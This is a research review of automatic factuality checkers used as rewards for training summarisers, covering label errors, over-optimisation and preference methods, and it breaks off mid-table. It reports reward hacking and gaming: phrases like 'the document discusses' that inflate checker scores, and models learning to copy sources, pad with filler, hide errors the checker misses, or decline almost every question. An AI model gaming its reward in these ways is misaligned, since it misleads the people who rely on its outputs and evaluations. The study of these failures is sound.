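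- Specially trained scorers, such as UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, learn from texts paired with statements that they do or don't support.
- Prompted language models receive the source, the summary and instructions for judging it, with no further training.

The categories overlap. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was trained on 21,000 synthetic examples and 14,000 pairs from ANLI, the dataset also used to train Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier.

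### Cases that surface features can't settle

A checker's results can match human labels even if it doesn't compare the meaning of the summary with that of the source, because unsupported summaries often look different from supported ones. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how much checkers depend on such differences. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone: shared word pairs, shared names and other entities, similarity between sentences, the proportion of new words and sentences, and how much shorter the summary was than the source.

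They then applied this network to other datasets and used its predictions to sort the summaries by difficulty. They labelled a summary easy if the network was confident and right, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium if the prediction was among the least confident fifth.

Ramprasad and Wallace measured how reliably QuestEval, SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored supported summaries above unsupported ones. All six did best on the easy cases and worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC already did much worse on the medium cases.

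In the hard cases, surface features point to the wrong answer, so the drop suggests that every checker relies on these features to some degree. Some of the drop may instead come from faulty labels. If people mislabelled an ordinary summary, the network would often seem confidently wrong about it, which would put the summary among the hard cases. Seo and colleagues found wrong labels on 6.7% of the items in a collection that draws on many of the same datasets.

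### Factual corrections and harmless edits

A good checker should raise its score when someone corrects an error and leave it almost unchanged when someone only rewords the summary. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that people had labelled as inconsistent with their sources and paired each with a minimally corrected version. They also had a GPT-4 model edit the summaries without changing the facts, for example by paraphrasing, shortening or reordering them.

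QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". The prompted model's scores most consistently rose after corrections and stayed about the same after harmless edits. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewrites, so the rewriting model may have introduced a few real errors that they missed.

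Another edit left the error in place and added an irrelevant sentence from the source. For every checker except QuestEval and the prompted model, this raised the score about as much as correcting the error did, or more.

A score meant to be the share of supported claims can reasonably rise when a supported claim is added. In a summary with four claims, one of them false, the addition raises that share from 0.75 to 0.80. Correcting the false claim instead raises it to 1.00, so the correction should increase the score five times as much as the addition.

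### Higher scores for empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that raise scores by finding word pairs that were unusually common in each checker's highest-scoring summaries. This led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary was consistent with the document. Neither the fragment nor the sentence contains any information about the source's subject.

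When given only these phrases, SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored them, on average, more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. This increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by small models, such as Llama-7B, and those by GPT-4 or Gemini.

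Individual scores could change much more. These are examples that Ramprasad and Wallace picked to illustrate the effect:

| Checker | Statement | Score alone | Score with an added phrase |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SummaC | 147 people are in critical condition, including 142 students | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on 29 November 2013 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 |

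Few summarisers write such phrases unprompted, so a checker can score well on an ordinary benchmark and still have this weakness. The prompted model's scores hardly changed.

### When the checker knows better than the source

Prompted models can fail in a different way, by judging a statement against what they learned in training instead of against the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini with claims from Wikipedia. Each claim had a false version and an article altered to support that version. The model gave the unsupported claim the higher score in only 0.2% of cases with the original article, where that claim was false, but in 3.1% with the altered article, where it was true. The average difference between its scores for supported and unsupported claims was also smaller with the altered article.

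An error rate of 3% is low, but the errors occur where the source conflicts with common knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues found that summarisers sometimes reverse a source's claims in such cases. A checker with the same bias towards common knowledge could approve those reversals.

Larger models also fail to notice when a sentence relies on outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 and four other language models a separate category for sentences that the source supports only with outside facts, like the one about Nicklaus and the Masters, but the models mostly classified such sentences as supported by the source alone. Roit and colleagues' classifier made similar mistakes when it accepted job titles that the article didn't contain.

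### Conditions for a valid checker

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, proposed five conditions that a checker should meet:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Boundedness | Scores fall between those of an unrelated summary and the reference summary |
| Sensitivity | The score falls as the number of errors rises |
| Robustness | The score responds to every common type of error |
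| Generality | The other conditions hold for different kinds of text |
| Human correlation | Scores agree with people's judgments |

Gabriel and colleagues inserted one to three errors into reference summaries of news articles and conversations. Average scores fell steadily as errors were added on many of the ten metrics they tested. This is a weak test for a reward, which has to distinguish individual summaries, because an average over 500 summaries can fall steadily even when individual scores are too noisy to be useful.

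FEQA was less sensitive to other errors than to wrong entities, such as names or numbers. On XSum, its average score fell from 27.9 to 15.8 when the summaries contained three wrong entities, but only to 26.1 when they contained three errors of other kinds. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores rose with the number of non-entity errors.

Correlation with human judgement was the hardest condition to meet. Gabriel and colleagues labelled the errors in 250 real summaries of XSum articles and 250 of conversations. A useful score should have a strong negative correlation with the number of errors, but the strongest was −0.17. FEQA's correlation on XSum was 0.04, slightly in the wrong direction.

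More recent checkers agree better with people, but they still don't work well on all kinds of text. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compares 14 automatic measures on seven datasets. SummaC's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.65 on a news dataset and 0.70 on research papers, but no conventional measure was reliable across all the subjects and document lengths. On summaries of clinical trials, the best entailment score in *Faithful by Design* had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness. The correlation was weakest for the rating of unsupported claims, which this kind of reward is meant to reduce.

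The boundedness condition sets the reference summary's score as the upper limit. This is questionable for XSum, because most of its references contain unsupported details and a fully faithful summary should score higher than those.

The five conditions also leave out resistance to manipulation. "Robustness" here covers different types of error, not harmless rewording or empty phrases. A checker could meet all five conditions on ordinary summaries and still give a high score to an empty phrase such as "the document discusses". This matters more for a reward than for a one-off evaluation, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

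### Tests on summaries by recent models

Most recent benchmarks report balanced accuracy, which averages how often the checker accepts supported text and how often it rejects unsupported text. A checker that guesses at random scores 50%, and so does one that accepts everything.

Balanced accuracy also determines how strongly a reward separates supported claims from unsupported ones. Suppose that a claim earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. Let $a$ be the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and $c$ the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A supported claim then earns $a$ on average and an unsupported claim earns $1-c$, so the difference is

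$$
a - (1-c) = a + c - 1 = 2B - 1
$$

where $B$ is the balanced accuracy. A perfect checker gives a difference of 1. In Ding and colleagues' test, which used sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other models, GPT-5 as a checker had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, which gives a difference of 0.65. MiniCheck had 60.8%, which gives only 0.22.

In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven prompted models on single facts from summaries of conversations. Six graduate students, divided between two tasks, supplied the human labels. *LongNovel* (2026) covers summaries of long passages of fiction. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses short passages with summaries on which popular checkers had disagreed.

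| Test | Unit judged | Prompted model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ding and colleagues | Sentence | 82.5% (GPT-5) | 60.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fact | 87.1% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | – |
| *LongNovel*, about 16,000 tokens | Summary | 78.5% (GPT-5.2) | 50.0% |
| *LongNovel*, about 100,000 tokens | Summary | 74.0% (GPT-5.2) | 31.0% |
| Bao and colleagues | Summary | 57.7% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 55.0% |

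The last row is low partly because Bao and colleagues deliberately left out the easy cases. A checker can score below 50% on *LongNovel* because unusable answers count as wrong. Many of the errors in that benchmark's summaries are also artificial, because language models inserted them into text written by people.

A checker can have a high balanced accuracy and still miss many errors. In Ding and colleagues' test, GPT-5 accepted 94% of the supported sentences but caught only 71% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck accepted 96% and caught 26%. Zhou and colleagues' best checker, DeepSeek-V3.2, rejected about 5% of all the facts in the full benchmark. If it rejected about the same share of the human-labelled sample, it accepted at least 94% of the supported facts there, and its balanced accuracy of 87.1% means that it missed about 20% to 26% of the unsupported ones.

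Rewarding only sentences that the source states explicitly would let fewer errors through, but it would also discourage sound inferences. Ding and colleagues also let GPT-5 consult web pages and had it separate explicitly stated sentences from those the source only implies. The model labelled over 60% of sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of these were unfaithful.

Examples in the prompt also improved 11 of the 12 language models that Seo and colleagues tested. On Bao and colleagues' difficult summaries, GPT-4o scored 56.3% without examples and 79.5% with a method from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that uses examples labelled by people.

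Training can require so many checks that smaller, weaker checkers are more practical. If it samples eight summaries for each of 5,000 sources, and each summary has 20 claims, one pass requires 800,000 checks. Seo and colleagues consider large models impractical for checking at this scale and recommend improving small ones. Training on the benchmark's own examples raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy in *LongNovel* from 48% to 76% on the longest passages. Part of that gain may come from learning to recognise the artificial errors, which the training and test examples share.

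### Errors in the human labels

All these accuracy figures assume that the human labels are right. Seo and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. They used language models to find 344 doubtful items and examined them by hand. They judged that 6.7% of the 1,749 items had wrong labels and another 9.1% were ambiguous. The true rates could be higher, because they did not examine items where the models agreed with a wrong label.

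Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among the checkers, behind OpenAI's o1 and two other models it had originally beaten. On the ambiguous items alone, MiniCheck matched the original labels far better than o1 did, so its earlier rank came partly from agreeing with debatable labels.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed 141 cases from two older benchmarks in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human label did not all agree. In 44 of these cases, both models flagged unsupported content that the original annotators had not, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43. In another 40 cases, both models accepted a summary that the annotators had rejected, and the reviewers agreed with the models in only 27. The reviewers had read the models' explanations, which may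 have swayed them, but the results still suggest that people overlook real errors and that a model is more reliable when it flags an error than when it accepts a summary.

Annotators may overlook errors because they judge a summary by its overall impression. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared human labels for whole summaries with the scores language models gave each sentence. If annotators followed a strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, their labels should match the lowest sentence score best. Instead, the labels matched the average score better than the lowest for all five models tested on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two.

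The strongest statistical result comes from HaluEval, but it is weak evidence about human judgement because Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as that dataset's annotator. AggreFact-Other, a mixed collection, provides better evidence. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that its annotators had accepted. A person reviewed 28 of the flagged sentences and found 22 unfaithful.

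### How often people agree

Annotators often disagree even when they know the task well. Most of the 11 people who labelled summaries for Bao and colleagues were experts in detecting hallucinations, but in some batches their agreement was no better than chance before they discussed their labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha as low as 0 (1 is perfect agreement). After discussion, alpha was 0.75 for clear cases and 0.58 when the labels included a "questionable" category. Seo and colleagues' annotators agreed on 52.4% of the doubtful items in a first round.

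Annotators disagree partly because some claims are open to interpretation. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) finds that, in summaries of short stories, most claims labelled unfaithful are also subjective, so readers can reasonably interpret them differently. Comparing summaries side by side may make the task easier. For *LongNovel*, annotators who saw a faithful and an unfaithful summary together reached an agreement of 0.90, though the errors were artificial, which may also have made them easier to spot.

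Disagreement over benchmark labels makes it harder to choose a checker to use as a reward. If 6.7% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect checker will score about 93%, and one that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong labels. A lead of two or three points on such a benchmark doesn't establish that one checker would make a better reward than another.

A checker trained on human labels can also learn the annotators' habits. If annotators accept summaries that are mostly right, the reward won't penalise an isolated fabrication. Labelling each sentence separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues found the same averaging across the claims within a sentence.

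For disputed claims, the reward depends on who did the labelling. Suppose 60% of annotators would accept the sentence about Nicklaus because they know what a green jacket means. A checker trained to predict individual annotators' labels would learn to score it at about 0.6. A checker trained on majority votes would learn to score it close to 1, although a different group of annotators could reverse that vote. Collecting more labels would measure the split more precisely, but it wouldn't determine whether outside knowledge should count.

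The designer has to make that decision before labelling begins, and can apply it by giving such statements their own label, as Ding and colleagues did. The designer can also leave claims that remain ambiguous out of the reward, so that training doesn't push the model towards one group's reading of them.

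## What do models learn when they are trained against an imperfect check?

A model trained against an imperfect check learns to produce whatever the check accepts, which can include the kinds of unsupported summaries it misses. A check good enough for measuring summaries can therefore fail as a training target.

Suppose a model writes 100 summaries, of which 70 are supported. The checker accepts those 70, catches 20 of the 30 unsupported ones and misses the other 10. Training then changes the 20 that the checker caught, with two extreme outcomes:

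| | Supported | Unsupported, caught | Unsupported, missed | Accepted by the checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| After training, errors corrected | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| After training, errors hidden | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

Before training, the checker overstates the share of supported summaries by 10 points. If training hides the errors, the overstatement grows to 30 points, although the checker hasn't changed. The reward is the same whether training hides the errors or removes them, so it doesn't favour removing them.

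The outcome can then depend on how often the starting model writes each kind of summary. Suppose that, for one source, 5% of its summaries are supported and 20% are unsupported but pass the checker. If both kinds get the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps them in the same ratio, with four undetected unsupported summaries for every supported one. Roit and colleagues' XSum summariser did better than this example, since human ratings of support rose about as much as the checker's acceptance rate.

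### Three ways a learned reward can mislead

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, studied reward models, which learn from human labels to score a text. They describe three ways in which a reward model can come to give bad text a high score:

- **Annotation errors:** people mislabel a whole group of examples in the same way.
- **Spurious correlations:** some feature happens to be common in good examples without making them good.
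- **Unfamiliar outputs:** the policy starts to write texts unlike any that people labelled, so the scores for them have no basis in human judgement.

Pang and colleagues used Sudoku to study annotation errors, because a program can check with certainty whether a completed grid is valid. The generator received the first part of a valid grid and had to fill in the rest. The reward model learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid, but 500 of these were actually invalid (0.05% of the whole set). All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did.

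On separate test grids, the reward model was 99.3% accurate, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the generated grids were valid and about 85% ended in 7. A generator trained by imitation on the same data, including the wrong labels, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

Pang and colleagues made the labelling error perfectly consistent, whereas real labelling errors are usually less consistent. Their experiment therefore shows that a tiny error can ruin training, but not how often this happens. Some real errors are systematic, though, such as accepting a summary because most of it is right.

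In a translation experiment, the reward model learned from translations in which experts had marked the errors. This data contained a spurious correlation, with 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in passages without errors. After training against this reward model, the translation model produced an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for training by imitation.

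In the example of unfamiliar outputs, a model was trained to summarise a group of news articles faithfully to each one, with rewards from a faithfulness classifier that was 79% accurate. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but after reinforcement learning, over 90% of the model's summaries had two or fewer. An article may technically entail such a short fragment, but nobody had judged whether it was an acceptable summary.

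High test accuracy gave no warning of any of these failures, because the test examples resembled the training examples and had the same gaps.

### Human ratings that fell as the reward rose

The best-known case in summarisation comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and a reward model $r$ learned to predict which one people would prefer:

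$$
p(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}
$$

A one-point difference in reward corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring summary is preferred. After moderate training against this reward, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries that people preferred to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times the size.

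Stiennon and colleagues then trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Human ratings rose at first and then fell, while the reward model predicted further improvement. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

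The resulting summaries are strange. Where one reference summary describes a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics, the over-optimised version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Six of the eight published samples mention an attempted compromise, which appears in none of the references. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. But a stock phrase repeated across unrelated posts is probably unsupported in many of them.

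All eight samples also end with a plea such as "pls halp". A separate test suggests that the reward model favoured such endings. The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question about two-thirds of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter one preferred it only about a quarter of the time.

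Automatic scores also become less informative as a policy improves. ROUGE agreed with labellers on 56.9% of pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, but on only 49.9% of pairs from the policy trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers fell from 69.7% to 62.3%. Agreement between labellers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so part of the decline occurred because the summaries had become harder to tell apart.

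### How over-optimisation scales

Human ratings cost too much to trace this rise and fall in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They had it label pairs of responses to general instructions and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

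Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The improvement in the large model's score followed

$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)
$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how quickly further training undoes it. The formula doesn't hold very close to the starting point. Setting its derivative to zero gives the peak:

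$$
d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*
$$

The improvement is gone at $e$ times this distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, reducing $\beta$ by a fifth roughly doubles the distance at which the score peaks and makes the peak about 70% higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

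Purely random errors can't easily explain why the score falls. Suppose the reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A summary with a reward two points above average would then have an expected quality one point above average. Quality would rise more slowly than the reward, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs that no longer resemble the reward model's training data, the same problem that produced Pang and colleagues' two-token summaries.

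Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's choices used in place of human judgement. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop over-optimisation.

In both studies, the "true" score came from a model and measured general quality rather than support from a source. The shape of the curve may carry over to support checkers, but the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may differ.

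### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the texts that the reward model was trained on. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the large model's score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Stopping early also requires another measure of quality to decide when to stop, because the reward keeps rising.

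The KL penalty is better at preventing rare tricks than common ones. If the starting model produces a pattern with probability $p$, a policy that always produces that pattern has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 0.04, the penalty is only 0.06 for a pattern found in one output in five, but 0.55 for a one-in-a-million pattern. If each pattern raises the reward by 0.1, training will favour the common one despite the penalty, but not the rare one.

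Models often learn to copy the source text. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the language model Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from retrieved passages and was rewarded for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. The next table shows the results with this reward alone and with two common defences. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

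| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact-match score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

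All three versions raised the reward but gave fewer correct answers than the untrained model. The damage was smallest with the KL penalty, but the model still refused more than twice as many questions as it had before training. With the penalty for copying, it refused most questions.

Changing what earned the reward worked better. A sentence now gets credit only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. Training also compares each sentence with the other sampled sentences, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of models and datasets, among sentences the model wrote itself, the share that were unsupported fell by a median of 38% and the number that were supported rose by a median of 46%. No other method in the comparison improved both figures in every combination.

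Kwa and colleagues showed theoretically in 2024 that a KL penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs get hugely inflated scores. A reward based on the share of supported sentences avoids this problem because it can't exceed 1, but the table shows that a bounded reward can still be hacked.

### Five factuality-training methods retested

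Researchers who report that a factuality reward worked have usually tested it with their own model, data and measure. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality methods (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH). Three use reinforcement learning and two learn from fixed sets of labelled responses. All five aim to make a model's statements true of the world in tasks without a source text, such as writing biographies and answering trivia questions. The results can therefore show how such rewards fail, but they do not measure how often summaries are faithful.

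None of the published results reproduced in full. Amatya and colleagues also trained all five methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on four datasets. No method did significantly better than the untrained model, except in two results on biographies. A checker compared each claim with web search results, and a language model then removed claims irrelevant to the request. For the F1 scores, 20 supported claims counted as full recall.

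| Biographies | Supported claims | Supported and relevant | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 12.0 | 10.6 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 9.0 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH's precision was significantly higher, but only because its typical biography was about three words long. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1 was also significant, but not when full recall required 23 claims instead of 20.

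These results don't prove that the original methods were ineffective. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published amount, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. FAITH's reinforcement stage covered about a tenth of the available prompts, twice each. In FactAlign's original test, the model its developers released beat its starting point, with an F1 of 0.441 against 0.415, but the retrained version did not.

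The study gives stronger evidence about faults in the rewards. Most of FactGRPO's reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in a response and $S$ is the number supported by evidence. A claim counts even if it has nothing to do with the request. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The response earned 0.93 out of 1 on this part of the reward.

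Such filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but the other methods that wrote long answers had similar or higher rates, up to 46%. The table also implies that FactGRPO's biographies contained about 1.1 irrelevant supported claims on average, fewer than the untrained model's 1.4. The reward gives credit for filler, but on this evidence training did not increase it in biographies. The 36% figure is probably too high. Two annotators audited a balanced sample of claims, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the claims that the language model had labelled irrelevant.

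A model trained with KnowRL's reward can fail in a different way, by learning to decline almost every question. The reward for correctness is +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward for answering is $3p-1$, so declining is better whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with the model declining 97% to 100% of questions, though a run that used the published settings and started with an imitation stage avoided this.

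The released KnowRL model also declines most questions. On 500 difficult trivia questions, the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the published gain, because that measure leaves out declined questions.

### Refreshing the checker

One defence against over-optimisation is to collect new human labels on what the policy currently writes and retrain the checker on them. If the policy has moved towards errors that the checker misses, annotators can mark those errors. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting labels and retraining. Their dataset grew to about 65,000 comparisons and took labellers thousands of hours.

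Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted improvement becomes

$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)
$$

Three rounds would give slightly more than double the improvement of a single round, at the distance where the single round would peak. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left the experiment to future work.

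New labels can't correct an error that the annotators themselves make. Pang and colleagues also point out that expert labels may cost too much to collect often enough. Labels for long sources are especially expensive because an annotator has to read the source before judging the summary.

### Testing with a different checker

A held-out checker is used only to measure the result of training. Suppose one accepts every supported summary and catches half of the errors that the training checker misses. In the example of 100 summaries, it would accept 95 if training had corrected the errors and 85 if training had hidden them. If it missed exactly the same errors as the training checker, it would accept all 100 in both cases.

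The held-out checker should therefore make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that whether reward models make different mistakes depends partly on pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They built 25 reward models for each task from five pretrained models that differed only in their random seeds. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

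When one reward model chose the summaries, others with the same pretraining also overrated them. A checker built on the same pretrained model is therefore a weak test, even if it was trained separately for its task. Different pretraining doesn't remove errors that all the checkers share, such as giving short summaries high scores.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* measured the share of unsupported sentences with a language model from a different family than the reward's checker, and human annotators confirmed that the share had fallen. It also tracked copying, length, empty sentences and refusals. These measurements revealed problems that a second support checker could have missed, because a copied sentence is supported by the source.

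### Human audits

Human audits don't depend on any checker's blind spots, and even a fairly small audit can reveal a large problem. In the example of 100 summaries, a random sample of 50 would contain about five unsupported summaries if training had corrected the errors, and about 15 if it had hidden them. A rule that treats ten or more unsupported summaries as a sign of hidden errors would be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. The sample has to come from the trained model, since an audit of the starting model would miss the change.

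Readers auditing summaries can miss problems they aren't looking for. For *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, two of the researchers read 200 random summaries from their trained models to see whether the topic reward had caused excessive repetition of topic words. They found no such case, so it is unlikely that more than about 1.5% of the models' summaries had this problem. But they were checking for one problem they had anticipated, and a summary without it could still contain invented facts.

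People who audit summaries for unsupported content have to compare each claim with the source, and they make mistakes too. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, the two annotators agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim only 78% of the time. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that the automatic checker had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. The checker's errors on that sample were therefore mostly rejections of supported claims, which would make its precision scores too low. A reward based on such a checker would discourage many supported claims, and an audit of only the accepted claims would not reveal this.

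## Do preference pairs, filtering or selection work as well as reinforcement learning?

Filtering worked less well than reinforcement learning in the one closely matched test. In Roit and colleagues' XSum experiment, people judged 31.3% of summaries to be supported when the model was trained to imitate filtered references, compared with 39.0% or 56.6%, depending on the setup, when it was trained with the entailment reward. Preference pairs and selection have also raised automatic support scores, but the researchers who reported those gains didn't compare these methods with reinforcement learning that used the same checker.

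Preference pairs, filtering and selection need less computation than reinforcement learning because they avoid repeatedly sampling summaries, scoring them and updating the model. A model that learns from a fixed set of scored summaries also has fewer chances to learn to produce errors that the checker misses.

### Direct preference optimisation

A preference pair is two summaries of the same source, with a label for the better one. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on such pairs, then used that model to train a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy on the pairs directly.

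They start from the usual objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, the best policy is

$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}
$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)
$$

In Stiennon and colleagues' formula, the probability that people prefer one summary depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both summaries, so it cancels. The policy can therefore take the place of the reward model. For a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

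$$
L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]
$$

Before training, $d$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.5$, doubling the probability of the preferred summary and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.41. The pair's weight in the next update falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

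The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Halving the preferred summary's probability and dividing the other's by eight would give the same 0.41. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the preferred summary becomes more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation matched or beat PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, on summary quality. They measured general preference, so the result doesn't show whether the two methods reduce unsupported content equally well.

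### Pairs on which two weak checkers agree

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used support checkers to label the pairs. Their method needs only source documents:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of each source. One is the top result of beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial summaries at every step. The other is either the second result of the same search or a greedy summary, which takes the most probable token each time.
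2. Two checkers score both summaries. SBERTScore matches each summary sentence with the source sentence closest in meaning and averages the similarities. SummaC estimates entailment.
3. A filter keeps the pair only if both checkers prefer the same summary.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation.

Similar summaries help because a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the facts than from style or structure. The filter discarded 27% to 37% of 1,000 pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

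Agreement between two checkers makes a label more reliable if they make different mistakes. If each picks the more faithful summary 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the agreed labels are right. But if both favour vague summaries, they will agree on wrong labels and the filter will keep them.

The table shows scores from AlignScore, a checker not used in training. BART and GPT-J had first learned by imitation on each dataset, while LLaMA and DeepSeek received only a prompt.

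| Dataset | Model | Before | General human preferences | Agreed pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XSum | BART | 61.9 | – | 86.6 |
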